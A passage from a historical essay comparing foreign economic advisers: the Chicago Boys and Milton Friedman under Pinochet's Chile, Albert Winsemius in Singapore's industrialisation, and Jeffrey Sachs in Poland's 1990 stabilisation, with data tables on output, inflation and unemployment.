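The new military government, which General Augusto Pinochet came to dominate, closed Congress and killed more than 3,000 people. It did not put the economists in charge at once. A general took over the central bank and a former rear admiral took over the finance ministry (Caputo and Ordóñez, 2024, *The failure of shock therapy during the Chilean military dictatorship (1974–1979)*). The Chicago Boys worked under them as advisers.

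The officers soon freed most prices and began returning seized businesses to their owners. They had less success with inflation. Allende's government had covered huge deficits by printing money, and estimates of inflation in 1973 range from 286 to 606 per cent. Harberger told Levy that colonels replaced the managers of state companies and received orders not to run deficits. The colonels ran deficits anyway, borrowing from banks headed by men they knew from military school.

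In July 1974 Jorge Cauas, an economist trained at Columbia University, became finance minister. Sergio de Castro, the leader of the Chicago Boys, became economy minister in April 1975 and finance minister at the end of 1976. Their reforms went well beyond controlling inflation. The government cut spending, lowered import duties from as much as 94 per cent to a uniform 10 per cent, and weakened the unions. Matamala writes that the government sold about 95 per cent of public companies, often cheaply and to buyers with ties to the regime. It later moved pensions into individual accounts at private companies, opened health insurance to private firms, and encouraged subsidised private schools.

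Chicago could not control whom its economists worked for after their training, and some of the reformers had close links to the companies that gained from the reforms. Two business groups, BHC and Cruzat-Larraín, profited from finance and exports and stood to gain from a rapid opening of the economy. The political scientist Eduardo Silva found that de Castro's senior colleagues all had personal or business ties to one group or the other. A former budget director recalled that these businessmen often discussed reforms with the policymakers.

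### Friedman's visit in March 1975

Friedman spent a week in Chile with Harberger in March 1975. A private foundation that depended on BHC's bank hosted him, and Lüders, then a BHC executive, organised the seminar at which he spoke. On 21 March Friedman met Pinochet for about 45 minutes. Edwards reports in *Milton Friedman's 1975 Visit and the Shock Treatment* that Friedman recommended cutting every budget item by 25 per cent. He warned that unemployment would rise but expected the worst to last only months.

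Friedman's reasoning depended on the inflation tax. When a government pays its bills with newly printed money, prices rise and everyone who holds the currency loses purchasing power. Chile's deficit was about 10 per cent of national output, while the money in people's hands was worth only about 3 per cent of it. To cover the deficit by taxing that money, the government needed inflation of roughly 330 per cent a year, which was close to the actual rate. A smaller deficit should therefore have meant lower inflation.

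Cauas announced a recovery plan on 24 April, three days after Friedman wrote to Pinochet with his advice, and many people concluded that Friedman had designed it. Montes shows that Chilean officials, mainly Chicago Boys, had already drawn it up. A Chilean magazine had reported in early April that the plan was under way and would be milder than what the visitors proposed.

Friedman's influence lay more in his endorsement. Business leaders at the seminar and some senior officers feared a sudden cut, and one business leader predicted an "earthquake" of unemployment. According to Edwards, the Chicago Boys were delighted that a world-famous economist had backed them in public, and hoped he would tip the balance within the armed forces. Friedman's name was useful in an argument among Chilean generals, as Kemmerer's had been in reassuring bankers in New York.

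### Output, inflation and jobs

In 1975 output fell by 12.9 per cent and industrial production by 28 per cent. The cuts, falling copper prices and a world recession all contributed. Inflation did not end within months. Caputo and Ordóñez argue that the government's first attempt to reduce the deficit, in 1974, was too small, and that people did not expect it to last.

They also point out that people were holding less money, which left a smaller base for the inflation tax. If a government halves its deficit from 10 to 5 per cent of output, but wary people also halve their money holdings from 3 to 1.5 per cent, the government still needs inflation of about 330 per cent to cover the deficit.

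Caputo and Ordóñez also give averages for each period of government:

| Period | Growth in output per year (%) | Budget deficit (% of output) | Inflation per year (%) | Unemployment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandri, 1958–1964 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 25.3 | 7.5 |
| Frei, 1964–1970 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 26.1 | 5.6 |
| Allende, 1970–1973 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 231.2 | 4.1 |
| Pinochet, 1973–1980 | 4.0 | −0.3 (surplus) | 150.7 | 12.6 |
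| Pinochet, 1980–1990 | 3.1 | −1.0 (surplus) | 19.5 | 11.8 |

Under Pinochet the budget moved into surplus and inflation eventually came down. But growth was no faster than under the two elected presidents before Allende, and unemployment was about twice as high.

In 1979 the government fixed the peso against the dollar, and by 1981 inflation was below 10 per cent, according to the timeline in Caputo and Saravia's *The History of Chile*. But Chilean prices kept rising faster than American ones, and with the exchange rate fixed, this made exports less competitive and imports cheaper. Foreign loans covered the trade deficit for a while. Drake counts Chile among the countries most successful at attracting such loans in the 1970s.

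The lending stopped as the Latin American debt crisis began. The economist Patricio Meller recalled that the Chicago Boys explicitly favoured doing nothing, because they expected the economy to adjust by itself. Output fell by 15 per cent, unemployment rose above 30 per cent and the central bank lost half its reserves. Pinochet removed de Castro in April 1982, and the government abandoned the fixed rate that year. It also had to rescue the banks. BHC's owners, who had been close to the reformers, lost their business empire in the crash.

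For the second time in fifty years, Chile had kept a fixed exchange rate into a slump on the advice of economists with American credentials. The Chicago Boys' teachers had not agreed about the policy. Montes records that Friedman supported the fixed rate when he returned to Chile in November 1981, but Harberger said in 2021 that a rigid rate made little sense for a country that depended on copper. Drake writes that some local disciples of foreign advisers become more zealous than the advisers themselves, citing the Chicago Boys as an example. That fairly describes their inaction in 1982, but Friedman had supported them on the exchange rate.

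More pragmatic ministers, above all Hernán Büchi from 1985 to 1989, managed the recovery. Growth averaged 3.1 per cent over the decade despite the collapse, so output must have grown quickly in the later years, although some of that growth only made up lost ground. The best years came after Chile returned to democracy in 1990, with output growing by 7.1 per cent a year until 1998. By Matamala's figures, poverty fell from 68 per cent in 1990 to 8.6 per cent in 2017.

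The elected governments kept the open economy, private investment and an independent central bank. They also signed trade agreements and raised some taxes to pay for social spending. Matamala, a critic of the Chicago Boys, accepts that their reforms laid some of the foundations for this growth. No one can know how much of the growth would have come without the reforms, or how much depended on what the later governments added.

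### Economics or ideology

The political scientist Juan Gabriel Valdés, later Chile's foreign minister, made the best-known case against the programme in *Pinochet's Economists* (1995). Drawing on the archives of the US aid agency and the Ford and Rockefeller foundations, he described a deliberate transfer of ideology from the United States to Chile. In his account, the sponsors wanted to counter left-wing economics, and they gave a small group of Chileans a doctrine and an institutional base from which to spread it. The graduates came home with "a sense of mission", believing they were bringing science and modernity to a backward debate.

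The programme's ideas were less foreign to Chile than its critics sometimes claim. Kemmerer had advocated balanced budgets there thirty years earlier. In July 1955 the Chilean government itself hired an American consultancy, the Klein-Saks mission, which also blamed inflation largely on the deficit. But opening the whole economy to imports and handing pensions to private companies went much further than Kemmerer's advice or the mission's.

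The graduates rejected Valdés's description. Dominique Hachette, who later directed the Catholic University's economics school, said he had received "good, scientific, positivist training". Harberger mainly replied that the ideas had worked and spread. He told Levy that opponents used to say no democracy would ever adopt such reforms, and then one Latin American democracy after another did. Argentina did in less than five years most of what had taken Chile fifteen.

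This is a good answer to the claim that the reforms can exist only under a dictatorship, but a weaker one to Valdés, because governments in the 1990s could freely adopt a policy that their predecessors had spread for political reasons in the 1950s. Harberger also conceded that military rule had made the change easier than it would have been in a democracy at that time and place.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chicago's professors already held views that suited Patterson's purpose, so he did not need to tell them what to teach. They could teach these views honestly, and many of their students could find the ideas convincing on their merits.

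### A teacher's responsibility

Chile was a democracy in 1956, and Harberger could not have known that his students would serve a military government. His and Friedman's actions after the coup are harder to defend, because by then they knew what kind of government Chile had.

Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, attacked Friedman in *The Nation* in August 1976 as "the intellectual architect and unofficial adviser" of the economic team. Three weeks later, agents of Pinochet's secret police killed Letelier with a car bomb in Washington. In 1975, Anthony Lewis of *The New York Times* suggested that the repression might be connected to an economic policy "that could not be imposed on a free society". De Castro gave this some support in 1976, when he said that only an authoritarian government could guarantee a person's effective freedom.

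Friedman answered that giving advice did not mean approving of the government that received it. He had advised communist Yugoslavia without anyone protesting. In Chile he turned down two honorary degrees and lectured at two universities on "The Fragility of Freedom". He also argued that ending inflation would help ordinary Chileans and improve the chances of a return to democracy. Democracy returned only fifteen years later, and mass protests after the economy collapsed were one of the serious threats to Pinochet.

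Friedman did think a university should refuse some agreements. In the early 1970s the Shah of Iran offered Chicago money for a professorship and a supply of graduate students, on the Chilean model. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, who was at the meeting, remembered Friedman ending the discussion by saying "we can't make such an agreement with a despot". The original contract with the Catholic University was acceptable by that rule, and a week's visit paid for by a private foundation was perhaps borderline. A private meeting with Pinochet, followed by a letter of detailed advice, seems closer to the agreement he had refused to make with the Shah.

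Harberger refused to consult for the Chilean government for at least five years because the political situation troubled him. But he went to Chile whenever he could and discussed policy over lunch with former students who had become ministers and central bankers. He remembered doing little more than encouraging them and urging them to weigh costs against benefits. This arrangement kept him off the government's payroll, but it also meant that he had no contract, published no report and did not have to explain his advice to anyone.

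Most of the people who called Friedman and Harberger to account were Americans. Students at Chicago set up a commission of inquiry, and protesters followed Friedman for five years, including to Stockholm when he received the Nobel Prize in 1976. Harberger turned down a post at Harvard partly because he did not want to spend his first years there answering accusations about Chile. Chileans who had lost their jobs in 1975 could do much less, because their government treated protest as a crime.

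### Chileans who did not speak for Chile

By some measures the programme was a model of local ownership. Chileans wrote *El Ladrillo*, drew up the 1975 recovery plan and ran the ministries, while their foreign teachers mostly stayed at home. But voters had never chosen these policies. The one presidential candidate who asked for the economists' programme found it too radical to use, and they carried it out only after the army had abolished elections. Funders of training abroad, including today's AI fellowships and courses, can produce local experts in this way, but they cannot make the rest of the country accept those experts as its representatives.

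The elected governments after 1990 kept much of the policy when they could have dropped it, and so gave it the consent it had lacked. But they governed under Pinochet's constitution, and many Chileans continued to see the economic system as imposed by the dictatorship. In October 2019 more than a million people marched against inequality and the privileges of the elite. Some of them wrote "Chao, Chicago" on the walls. Gabriel Boric, a former student leader who promised to end the economic model, won the presidency in 2021. Voters then rejected two proposed new constitutions, one drafted mainly by the left and the other mainly by the right.

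Boric's successor, José Antonio Kast, is the brother of Miguel Kast, a Chicago Boy who served Pinochet as labour minister and head of the central bank. El Ciudadano's *Economic Expert Warns Kast Repeats Dictatorial Mistakes with Tax Cuts* (2026) reports that Ffrench-Davis has accused the president of repeating the military government's mistake of cutting taxes and spending together. By contrast, the columnist Ian Vásquez welcomes Kast's change of direction in *El regreso de Chile* (2026) and says that Chileans had broadly supported the economic model until they lost their way.

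## Albert Winsemius and Singapore's industrial policy

Albert Winsemius, a Dutch economist, advised Singapore for more than twenty years, always under the same ruling party. Kemmerer, by contrast, left each country after a few months, and Chicago's professors mostly taught from home. During Winsemius's time as adviser, Singapore went from mass unemployment to a shortage of workers. People who believe in foreign advice often cite him, as do Singapore's leaders. Petir's *7 excerpts from DPM Heng’s speech at launch of book* (2022), on the ruling party's website, presents his work as proof of the founding leaders' openness to ideas.

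### The United Nations mission of 1960–61

Singapore won internal self-government from Britain in 1959. The new government, under Lee Kuan Yew of the People's Action Party (PAP), had 1.6 million people to provide for, two-fifths of them aged fifteen or under. The island's economy depended mainly on handling its neighbours' trade, which was under pressure. The finance minister, Goh Keng Swee, asked the United Nations for experts who had helped their own countries to industrialise.

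Winsemius later said that Goh had picked him personally after turning down two UN candidates. *Albert Winsemius* (Stoelinga, 2020), a biography that draws on UN files, describes a less flattering selection process. Officials considered about ten people. The UN rejected Singapore's suggestion, the American Eugene Staley, and the others were unavailable or unsuitable. Winsemius had run the Dutch government's industrialisation department after the Second World War and then worked for the arms maker Hispano-Suiza. By his own account, he knew very little about Singapore.

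Winsemius arrived in early October 1960. The UN had sent him, but he was soon working mainly for Goh. By November he had decided that several of his team had the wrong expertise, and he agreed with Goh to replace them before UN headquarters could object. "I'd done it and they have to do it," he recalled. Singapore paid for the second team.

The mission put unemployment at about 12 per cent of a workforce of 498,000. Winsemius thought the true figure was 30 to 35 per cent, counting street hawkers, unpaid relatives in family businesses and people with only a few hours' work. The mission calculated that Singapore needed 214,000 new jobs in ten years, or about 412 a week, because so many children would soon reach working age. Manufacturing had shrunk by about 20 per cent in the previous few years, which the mission blamed mostly on strikes and union demands and partly on lost export markets.

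Winsemius's report ruled out heavy industry and proposed making building materials, metal goods such as pipes and tools, household electrical appliances, and simple chemical products such as soap and matches, as well as building and repairing ships. The home market was too small to provide jobs for everyone, so much of the output would have to be exported. The programme needed 813 million Malayan dollars (M$) over ten years from local and foreign investors.

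### How much of the plan was new

Goh had his own plan before Winsemius arrived. By June 1960 he had shown British and Australian diplomats a five-year programme that relied on private investors and included industrial estates and an economic development board. The World Bank wanted the plan worked out further before it would lend. Stoelinga concludes that the mission's report gave the Bank the justification it needed. Kemmerer had helped Andean governments borrow in New York in much the same way.

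The mission planned for ten years instead of five and was more cautious about jobs. Goh hoped for nearly full employment by the end of 1964, but his published plan cited a UN expert's estimate that industry could add at most 30,000 jobs by then. Earlier advisers had expected Singapore's factories to sell to a common market with Malaya, its larger neighbour. Winsemius favoured such a market but thought it might take ten years and that Singapore therefore had to be ready to industrialise alone.

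### The Economic Development Board

The government set up the Economic Development Board (EDB) in August 1961, with a loan of M$100 million. Winsemius wanted a non-political board with directors from every part of the economy, and thought its most important department would be the one that promoted Singapore to investors. He modelled it on his old department in The Hague, which he said had attracted some 400 foreign companies in five years.

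A foreign company normally had to apply to separate offices for land, permits and tax relief. The EDB dealt with all of them on the company's behalf. Winsemius had tried this in the Netherlands, where he once put representatives of the oil company Aramco in a room with fourteen Dutch officials. Aramco had every permit it needed by about lunchtime.

Winsemius strongly recommended an old acquaintance, the Dutch-born Israeli professor J. F. Cahen, to run the EDB. Eric Mayer, an Israeli official whom Goh had met on a visit to Israel, became managing director instead. Mayer and his staff adopted the mission's advice on attracting investors almost word for word.

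James Puthucheary, who ran the existing industrial promotion board, had expected to lead the new one. He recalled in *Early 1961 : Establishment of the Economic Development Board* that Mayer and Winsemius both wanted the new board to be "a private enterprise", as Goh did. Puthucheary thought the state should own strategic heavy industry, so the foreign experts had sided with Goh in an argument within the PAP.

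### Two decades of visits

Winsemius went home in June 1961, and officials sent him reports and copies of *The Straits Times*. Singapore joined the new federation of Malaysia in 1963 and separated from it on 9 August 1965. Within a week the government asked him to come back. He returned that September as the personal guest of Goh and Hon Sui Sen, the EDB's chairman, and advised the government until the early 1980s.

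*Singapore: The Improbable Nation*, an anonymous compilation, describes Winsemius as an unpaid adviser who visited once a year. Neither point is well established, and he certainly came twice between September 1965 and February 1966. If he took no salary, he had less reason to tell ministers what they wanted to hear, but the ministers who kept inviting him were still his only employer.

They accepted much of his advice, though not all of it:

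| Proposal | What the government did | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| One agency to attract and help investors, 1960–61 | Adopted it; Goh had already planned one | The EDB |
| A common market with Malaya on the European model, 1961 | Put political union first and used another expert's plan | Nobody; the union failed |
| Eight to ten large foreign firms with their own export markets, 1965–66 | Made such firms central to its policy | The EDB |
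| A council to guide wages, 1971 | Adopted it in 1972 | The economist Lim Chong Yah |
| Steep wage increases, early 1970s | Mostly postponed them | Nobody until 1979 |
| Retirement at 60 instead of 55, 1983 | Adopted it gradually | Ministers and the wages council |

Winsemius had wanted Jean Monnet, an architect of European integration, and the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen to advise on the common market, but the job went to the French economist Jacques Rueff. Winsemius warned in 1963 that the resulting plan would not work. He had declined to join the group working on it, however, and later wondered whether that had been a mistake.

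Winsemius's closeness to ministers made some outsiders doubt his independence. In a memorandum of February 1966 he urged Western governments to give Singapore's exports special access to their markets, arguing that more unemployment would help the communists and endanger British bases. Lee sent the paper to the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, as the assessment of "an eminent industrialist". Australian diplomats doubted that it was the work of an unbiased observer, because it repeated PAP leaders' recent arguments, sometimes in the same phrases, and in one place referred to Singapore as "we".

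### Jobs and growth

The first five years were disappointing. By Stoelinga's figures, new industry had created 19,000 jobs by the end of 1965, out of more than 80,000 expected within ten years, and manufacturing's share of output had risen only from 11 to 13 per cent. The government had allocated 364 of the 2,041 hectares at Jurong, the main industrial estate. Output per person fell by 2.9 per cent in 1964. Indonesia's hostility to the Malaysian federation hurt trade, as did Singapore's quarrels with the rest of the federation.

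Growth then accelerated. By 1967 Jurong had 108 factories in full production. Output grew by an average of more than 10 per cent a year from 1966 to 1973, and by 1980 manufacturing made up more than a quarter of output. Singapore reached full employment in 1971 and began to recruit tens of thousands of Malaysian workers.

Winsemius liked to say that he had promised to end unemployment in ten years and that it took nine. In December 1960, however, he told British diplomats that significant unemployment could disappear by the end of 1965 if Singapore accepted all his recommendations. Significant unemployment lasted several years past that date.

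### The left and the unions

Much of what is known about his private advice comes from interviews he recorded in 1982. The National Archives of Singapore's *WINSEMIUS, Albert (Dr)* lists nearly eight and a half hours of them. He recalled that when he delivered his preliminary report, Lee asked him to summarize it. Winsemius replied that Lee could forget about economic development unless he eliminated the communists from the government, the unions and the streets. He said that as an economist he did not care how Lee did it, and that Lee could jail them, expel them or "even kill them".

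Lee remembered giving "a mirthless laugh", because the left was then strong enough to threaten his government. In July 1961 the PAP split. Many of its members formed a rival party, the Barisan Sosialis, and 43 of 130 unions went with them. In February 1963 the authorities began Operation Coldstore, in which they detained or banished 113 left-wing politicians, union leaders, journalists and teachers without trial. They included Puthucheary, who had joined the Barisan and could not return to Singapore until 1990. In 1967 Lee told an audience of lawyers that the government still held more than a hundred political detainees "against whom we are unable to prove anything in a court of law".

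The crackdown would probably have happened without Winsemius. The British had locked up left-wing leaders in the 1950s, and the British and Malayan governments backed Operation Coldstore. The historian Loh Kah Seng, whom Stoelinga quotes, finds it "difficult to say who influenced whom" but thinks that Winsemius reinforced the PAP leaders' methods. Even so, Winsemius made removing the opposition a condition of his plan, so he bears a responsibility that Friedman did not bear in Chile.

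It is unclear whether growth required restricting the unions. Strikes had already fallen steeply before Winsemius arrived, from about 946,000 working days lost in 1955 to 27,000 in 1959, although they rose again to 152,000 in 1960. Foreign companies liked the calm that followed the restrictions, but nobody can tell whether free unions would have kept them away, given Singapore's good port and responsive ministers.

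The National Trades Union Congress, a federation allied with the PAP, gave Winsemius a gold medal in 1976, and he was prouder of it than of any other medal. It shows that the surviving unions were grateful to him, but it is little evidence of how members of the unions the government had broken up felt. Only thirteen left-wing unions were left in 1969, down from thirty in 1966.

### High wages and the recession of 1985

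In 1965 Winsemius thought that Singapore's wage costs might be 25 to 30 per cent too high and advised the government to hold wages steady. Once everyone had a job, he wanted wages to rise steadily. Cheap labour let employers hire more immigrants instead of buying machines, which kept productivity low and gave them no reason to pay more. Rising wages would force them to mechanise or close, and their workers could move to better jobs.

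The National Wages Council, founded in 1972, was meant to manage those increases. It brought government, employers and unions together to recommend a wage rise each year. *Semi-archives and Interim Archives* (Loh and Goh, 2022) uses labour ministry files to trace the idea to Winsemius, who had adapted it from a Dutch institution. In January 1972 he proposed a national increase of 8 to 10 per cent. After the oil crisis of 1973, he and the ministers lost their nerve and agreed to smaller rises. He later called this "a major mistake".

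Winsemius set out his remedy in a two-page paper dated May 1979, *Vicious Circle of Low Wages*. By his later account, it called for wage increases of 20, 19 and 19 per cent over three years. Employers on the council wanted to go more slowly. They also disagreed with the government about the average monthly wage, which the government put at $522 and the employers at $382. The two sides settled on $450, and on an increase that Loh and Goh put at 20 per cent. Textile and electronics makers suffered badly. A German manufacturer complained that the EDB "lured us here and then dropped us like hot potatoes".

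In 1985 Singapore had its first recession since independence. A government committee reported the next year that labour costs had risen faster than productivity, though it also blamed weak demand abroad and a slump in construction. The government cut employers' compulsory pension contributions from 25 to 10 per cent of wages and asked for wage restraint.

The high-wage policy therefore contributed to the recession but did not cause it alone. Labour costs also kept rising after Winsemius's three years ended. His diagnosis of the 1970s may still have been right, because an economy cannot grow indefinitely by importing cheap workers. He was less convincing on how quickly firms could adapt. The economic historian W. G. Huff doubted that a wages council could achieve the productivity growth the policy depended on. Winsemius had retired by 1985, and others had to deal with the consequences.

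### Whether the adviser mattered

Singapore had many advantages, including a major port, British bases that provided jobs, and workers whom the mission found industrious and quick to learn. Mayer said in 1961 that it was "completely wrong" to call Singapore underdeveloped. American and Japanese companies were also looking for sites in Asia when the EDB was trying to attract them.

The contrast between the two halves of the 1960s is another reason not to give Winsemius too much credit. He recommended exports and foreign investment in both 1961 and 1965, but progress was slow after the first report and very fast after the second. Between the two reports, Singapore left Malaysia, and Indonesia's campaign against the federation ended soon afterwards. In 1968 Parliament passed strict new labour laws. These changes and growing world trade explain more of the difference than anything new in his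 advice.

Similar advice did not work as well elsewhere. Winsemius had served on development missions to Jamaica and Suriname, which also planned ten years of industrialisation, but neither country grew like Singapore. His two UN missions to Singapore were "extremely modest", according to The HEAD Foundation's *Winsemius in Singapore's Economic History* (2017), but the government soon endorsed his advice and built it into its State Development Plan of 1961.

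Advisers look better when their clients are capable, and Winsemius's reputation rests largely on advice that Goh had already vetted. Goh understood the economics himself, consulted the World Bank and the Israelis as well as the UN, and used what suited him. He also had officials who could turn a recommendation into a factory site. A weaker government might have welcomed the same report and never acted on it.

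Singapore's capable government had little reason to keep inviting Winsemius back for two decades if he was useless. He knew how American and European executives chose a site, which few people in Singapore did in 1960, and he had built an investment agency before. In September 1965, when some Singaporeans doubted that their country could survive alone, he told them that they now had their hands free and should use them. The best documentary evidence of his influence concerns wages, where results were mixed. For the more successful industrial plan, historians depend heavily on his own recollections and those of PAP leaders, because most government files remain closed.

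Winsemius told interviewers in 1993 that he had no particular reason for saying ten years. He trusted a sum on a grocer's paper bag more than econometrics, and in his experience people could do an unbelievable amount once they wanted to.

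## Jeffrey Sachs and Poland's stabilisation plan

Winsemius had twenty years to see the results of his advice and revise it. Poland's first government led by non-communists took office on 12 September 1989 and set out to end hyperinflation and free most of the economy from 1 January 1990. Its best-known foreign adviser was Jeffrey Sachs, a Harvard economist who later worked in Russia and directed the Harvard institute that ran an advisory project there.

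Sachs was already known for his work in Bolivia, where he advised the government that ended inflation of more than 20,000 per cent in the mid-1980s. He also urged Bolivia to keep defaulting on its foreign debt until its creditors agreed to reduce it, and the country eventually cleared its debt to commercial banks for 11 cents on the dollar. Poland was also unable to pay its foreign debt, which was about $40 billion.

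### Sachs, Lipton and their sponsor

In *What I did in Russia*, Sachs (2012) recalls that Poland's communist government asked for his help with its debt in January 1989. He declined because Solidarity, the trade union movement led by Lech Wałęsa, was still illegal. He arrived on 5 April, the day an agreement between the government and Solidarity legalised the union. Another American economist, David Lipton, soon joined him. After Solidarity's success in the June elections, Jacek Kuroń, one of its leaders, asked the two economists to write a reform plan.

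In *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity*, Lipton and Sachs (1989) called for a sudden jump to a market economy, with free prices, no subsidies and a single exchange rate. They also promised to cushion workers' incomes by putting between half and three-quarters of the money saved on subsidies into higher wages and ending the existing tax on large wage increases. Workers' councils would have more say in running state firms.

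The financier George Soros, not Poland, paid for this work through the Stefan Batory Foundation, his charity in Warsaw, as he writes in *Underwriting Democracy* (1991). The Spectator (1989) reported in December that Sachs had made twelve trips in nine months with Soros's money, so the arrangement was public, unlike Kemmerer's retainer from Dillon, Read. Lipton and Sachs (1990) also acknowledged support from a United Nations University institute in Helsinki.

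Under Soros's own plan for the Polish debt, creditors would exchange their claims for shares in state enterprises, which an independent agency with Western representatives would oversee and sell. Dudek (2019), in *Spór wokół programu gospodarczego w rządzie Tadeusza Mazowieckiego*, a history based partly on cabinet minutes, notes that the potential profits were enormous. Officials at the US National Security Council thought no Polish government could accept such a loss of sovereignty, and nobody carried the plan out. Sachs wanted creditors to cancel much of the debt, which suggests that he was not simply promoting his sponsor's scheme. But Poles had good reason to ask what Soros wanted, because he ran an investment fund.

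### Balcerowicz and his team

The new finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, had been preparing for much longer than Sachs. In an interview with Wellisz (2017) in *Window of Opportunity*, he said he had put together a team of economists in the 1970s to study how to reform socialism. After the government imposed martial law in December 1981, the team had no hope of major reforms, so they felt free to study private ownership and free markets. Balcerowicz accepted the ministry on condition that reform would be fast and radical and that he could bring his own people. When he first met Sachs and Lipton in early September, he showed them his outline and asked them to keep helping.

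Dudek names six main writers of the final programme: Balcerowicz, his officials Stefan Kawalec and Wojciech Misiąg, the two Americans, and Stanisław Gomułka, a Polish economist who had taught for years in Britain. He finds that Sachs mattered mostly because he persuaded Solidarity politicians who knew little economics. In August Sachs told members of parliament that Poland could get a billion dollars in aid, but only if it did something spectacular. When some of them raised the social costs, he replied that the country's biggest industry was standing in queues. Even Soros thought Gomułka had more influence in the end.

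The IMF had more power than any adviser, because Western governments would not give significant help without its approval. In December its officials rejected a draft budget that assumed 140 per cent inflation, and the government lowered the figure to 95 per cent and raised its forecast for the fall in real wages from 8 per cent to more than 20. But Balcerowicz refused the IMF's request for a complete wage freeze. By one account, Michael Bruno, the head of Israel's central bank, who came to Warsaw with the IMF, was surprised that the Poles had chosen the harshest option on offer.

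The prime minister, Tadeusz Mazowiecki, was less sure. He complained that Balcerowicz was making him buy a pig in a poke, and he considered dismissing him. He asked the head of the IMF mission how long incomes would fall and was told three or four months. By Dudek's estimate, the fall lasted more than two years. Kuroń, now labour minister, defended Balcerowicz by telling the cabinet that nobody had proposed an alternative. Some economists had published more gradual plans, but the IMF would have had to accept them. Kuroń later called his support for the programme a sin.

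The cabinet approved the bills on 6 and 7 December, and parliament passed ten laws before the end of the month, according to Wikipedia's *Balcerowicz Plan*. Balcerowicz told Wellisz that the government had a majority and that long explanations would have wasted precious time. He believed that people accept radical change more readily than usual during a short period after a political breakthrough, which he called "extraordinary politics". Poles had shown their trust in Solidarity when they voted in June, but that was before Lipton and Sachs wrote even their outline, and the final programme was much harder on wages than that outline.

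### The measures of 1 January 1990

By October 1989 prices were rising by more than 50 per cent a month. The government had been covering its deficit with money from the central bank, and the law required wages to rise with prices. *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe* (Lipton and Sachs, 1990) explains how the programme tackled this.

The government first removed most of the remaining price controls, leaving them on only about 5 per cent of consumer goods. It still set coal and electricity prices, but raised them by 300 to 600 per cent. Higher prices encouraged producers to sell and made buyers more careful, so goods returned to the shops.

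Poland then cut subsidies by about 8 per cent of national output and barred the central bank from lending to the government, apart from small seasonal amounts. The central bank charged the state banks 36 per cent interest for January alone. Credit for businesses became very expensive, which gave firms that had hoarded materials good reason to use or sell them.

Freeing prices could have set off another round of wage and price increases. State firms had no private owner to resist pay claims, so the government taxed wage increases above a limit. In January a firm's wage bill could rise without being taxed by only 30 per cent of the increase in prices. Prices that month were 78 per cent higher than in December, so the limit was about 23 per cent. Wages that rose by 23 per cent bought about 31 per cent less at official prices. A firm that went slightly over the limit paid two zlotys in tax for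 every extra zloty of wages, and one that went further over paid five. Lipton and Sachs had proposed in July to abolish this tax, but it had become a central part of the programme.

Finally, the government made the zloty convertible for trade. Officials had previously rationed dollars at an artificially low price. Importers could now buy as many dollars as they needed at a fixed rate of 9,500 zlotys each, though firms could not buy them simply to hold or to invest abroad. The government also removed most limits on imports. The fixed exchange rate kept the zloty price of imported goods steady, so a Polish factory that raised its own prices too far risked losing customers to foreign competitors.

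None of these measures involved selling state enterprises. Poland had more than 7,800 of them, and the rules for privatisation were still not ready in spring 1990. Sachs admits that he had no detailed strategy for selling large firms at first and expected it to take about five years. He later supported putting state firms into national investment funds, which Poland did slowly and on a small scale. He now thinks it was probably good that Poland did not rely more on the funds.

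### The stabilisation fund and the debt

Poland needed dollar reserves to keep its promise to sell dollars at a fixed price. At the start of 1990 its liquid reserves would have paid for about one month of imports from the West. Western governments therefore set up a $1 billion stabilisation fund to back the zloty, and the IMF agreed to lend another $700 million.

Sachs lobbied hard for this money. He explained Poland's request for an American contribution in his *Letter to General Scowcroft, September 27, 1989*, addressed to President Bush's national security adviser. By Sachs's account, IMF officials had said it would be impossible to raise the money, and officials in Washington warned the Poles not to listen to his ideas about debt. David Mulford, a senior US Treasury official, also helped in late December by pressing several governments that were slow to pay their share.

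The interest due on Poland's debt in 1990 was about $3.6 billion, more than 40 per cent of its earnings from exports to the West. In February its government creditors let it postpone nearly all payments to them until after March 1991. Poland meanwhile paid the commercial banks no interest on its longer-term loans. Sachs reports that Poland had won a 50 per cent reduction of its debts by 1991. In 1994 the banks cut a further $13.2 billion of debt by 42.5 per cent.

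The suspension of debt payments probably did more for Poland in 1990 than the stabilisation fund. Poland's reserves grew by $2.2 billion that year, less than the interest it would otherwise have owed. The fund mainly gave people a reason to trust the exchange rate. The permanent debt reductions came too late to help end hyperinflation, but they made later growth easier to sustain.

Kemmerer was valuable to his clients because lenders trusted him, whereas Sachs argued Poland's case against its lenders and largely won on debt. This role gave Sachs a reason to favour the boldest possible programme, because he had told the Poles that a cautious one would bring them no money.

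### Inflation, output and unemployment

Kolodko and Nuti (1997), in *The Polish Alternative*, give these figures:

| Year | Change in output (%) | Rise in consumer prices during the year (%) | Unemployment at year-end (%) | Private sector's share of output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 0.2 | 639.6 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| 1990 | −11.6 | 249.3 | 6.5 | 30.9 |
| 1991 | −7.0 | 60.4 | 12.2 | 42.1 |
| 1992 | 2.6 | 44.3 | 14.8 | 45.4 |
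| 1993 | 3.8 | 37.6 | 16.4 | 47.5 |
| 1994 | 5.2 | 29.5 | 16.0 | 53.0 |
| 1995 | 7.0 | 21.6 | 14.9 | 62.0 |
| 1996 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 70.0 |

The programme ended hyperinflation quickly. Finance ministry officials estimated that prices more than doubled in January 1990, mostly in the first two weeks, but by March prices were rising by only about 5 per cent a month. Queues almost disappeared. Inflation took much longer to fall to ordinary levels, and was still above 18 per cent in 1996.

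The advisers were too optimistic about output and jobs. According to Kolodko and Nuti, Sachs expected a recovery after six months, and Gomułka forecast growth of 4.7 per cent for 1991, but output fell by 7 per cent. Kuroń, who was not an economist, predicted a million unemployed by the end of 1990 and was almost exactly right.

### The voters' response

Mazowiecki ran for president in November 1990 and finished third, behind Wałęsa and Stanisław Tymiński, a businessman few Poles had heard of before the campaign. Three more governments followed in less than three years. In September 1993 the former communists, now calling themselves social democrats, won the general election after promising to reduce the social costs of reform.

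But they kept the market economy, which shows that support for it went well beyond the people who had introduced it. Balcerowicz returned as finance minister from 1997 to 2000.

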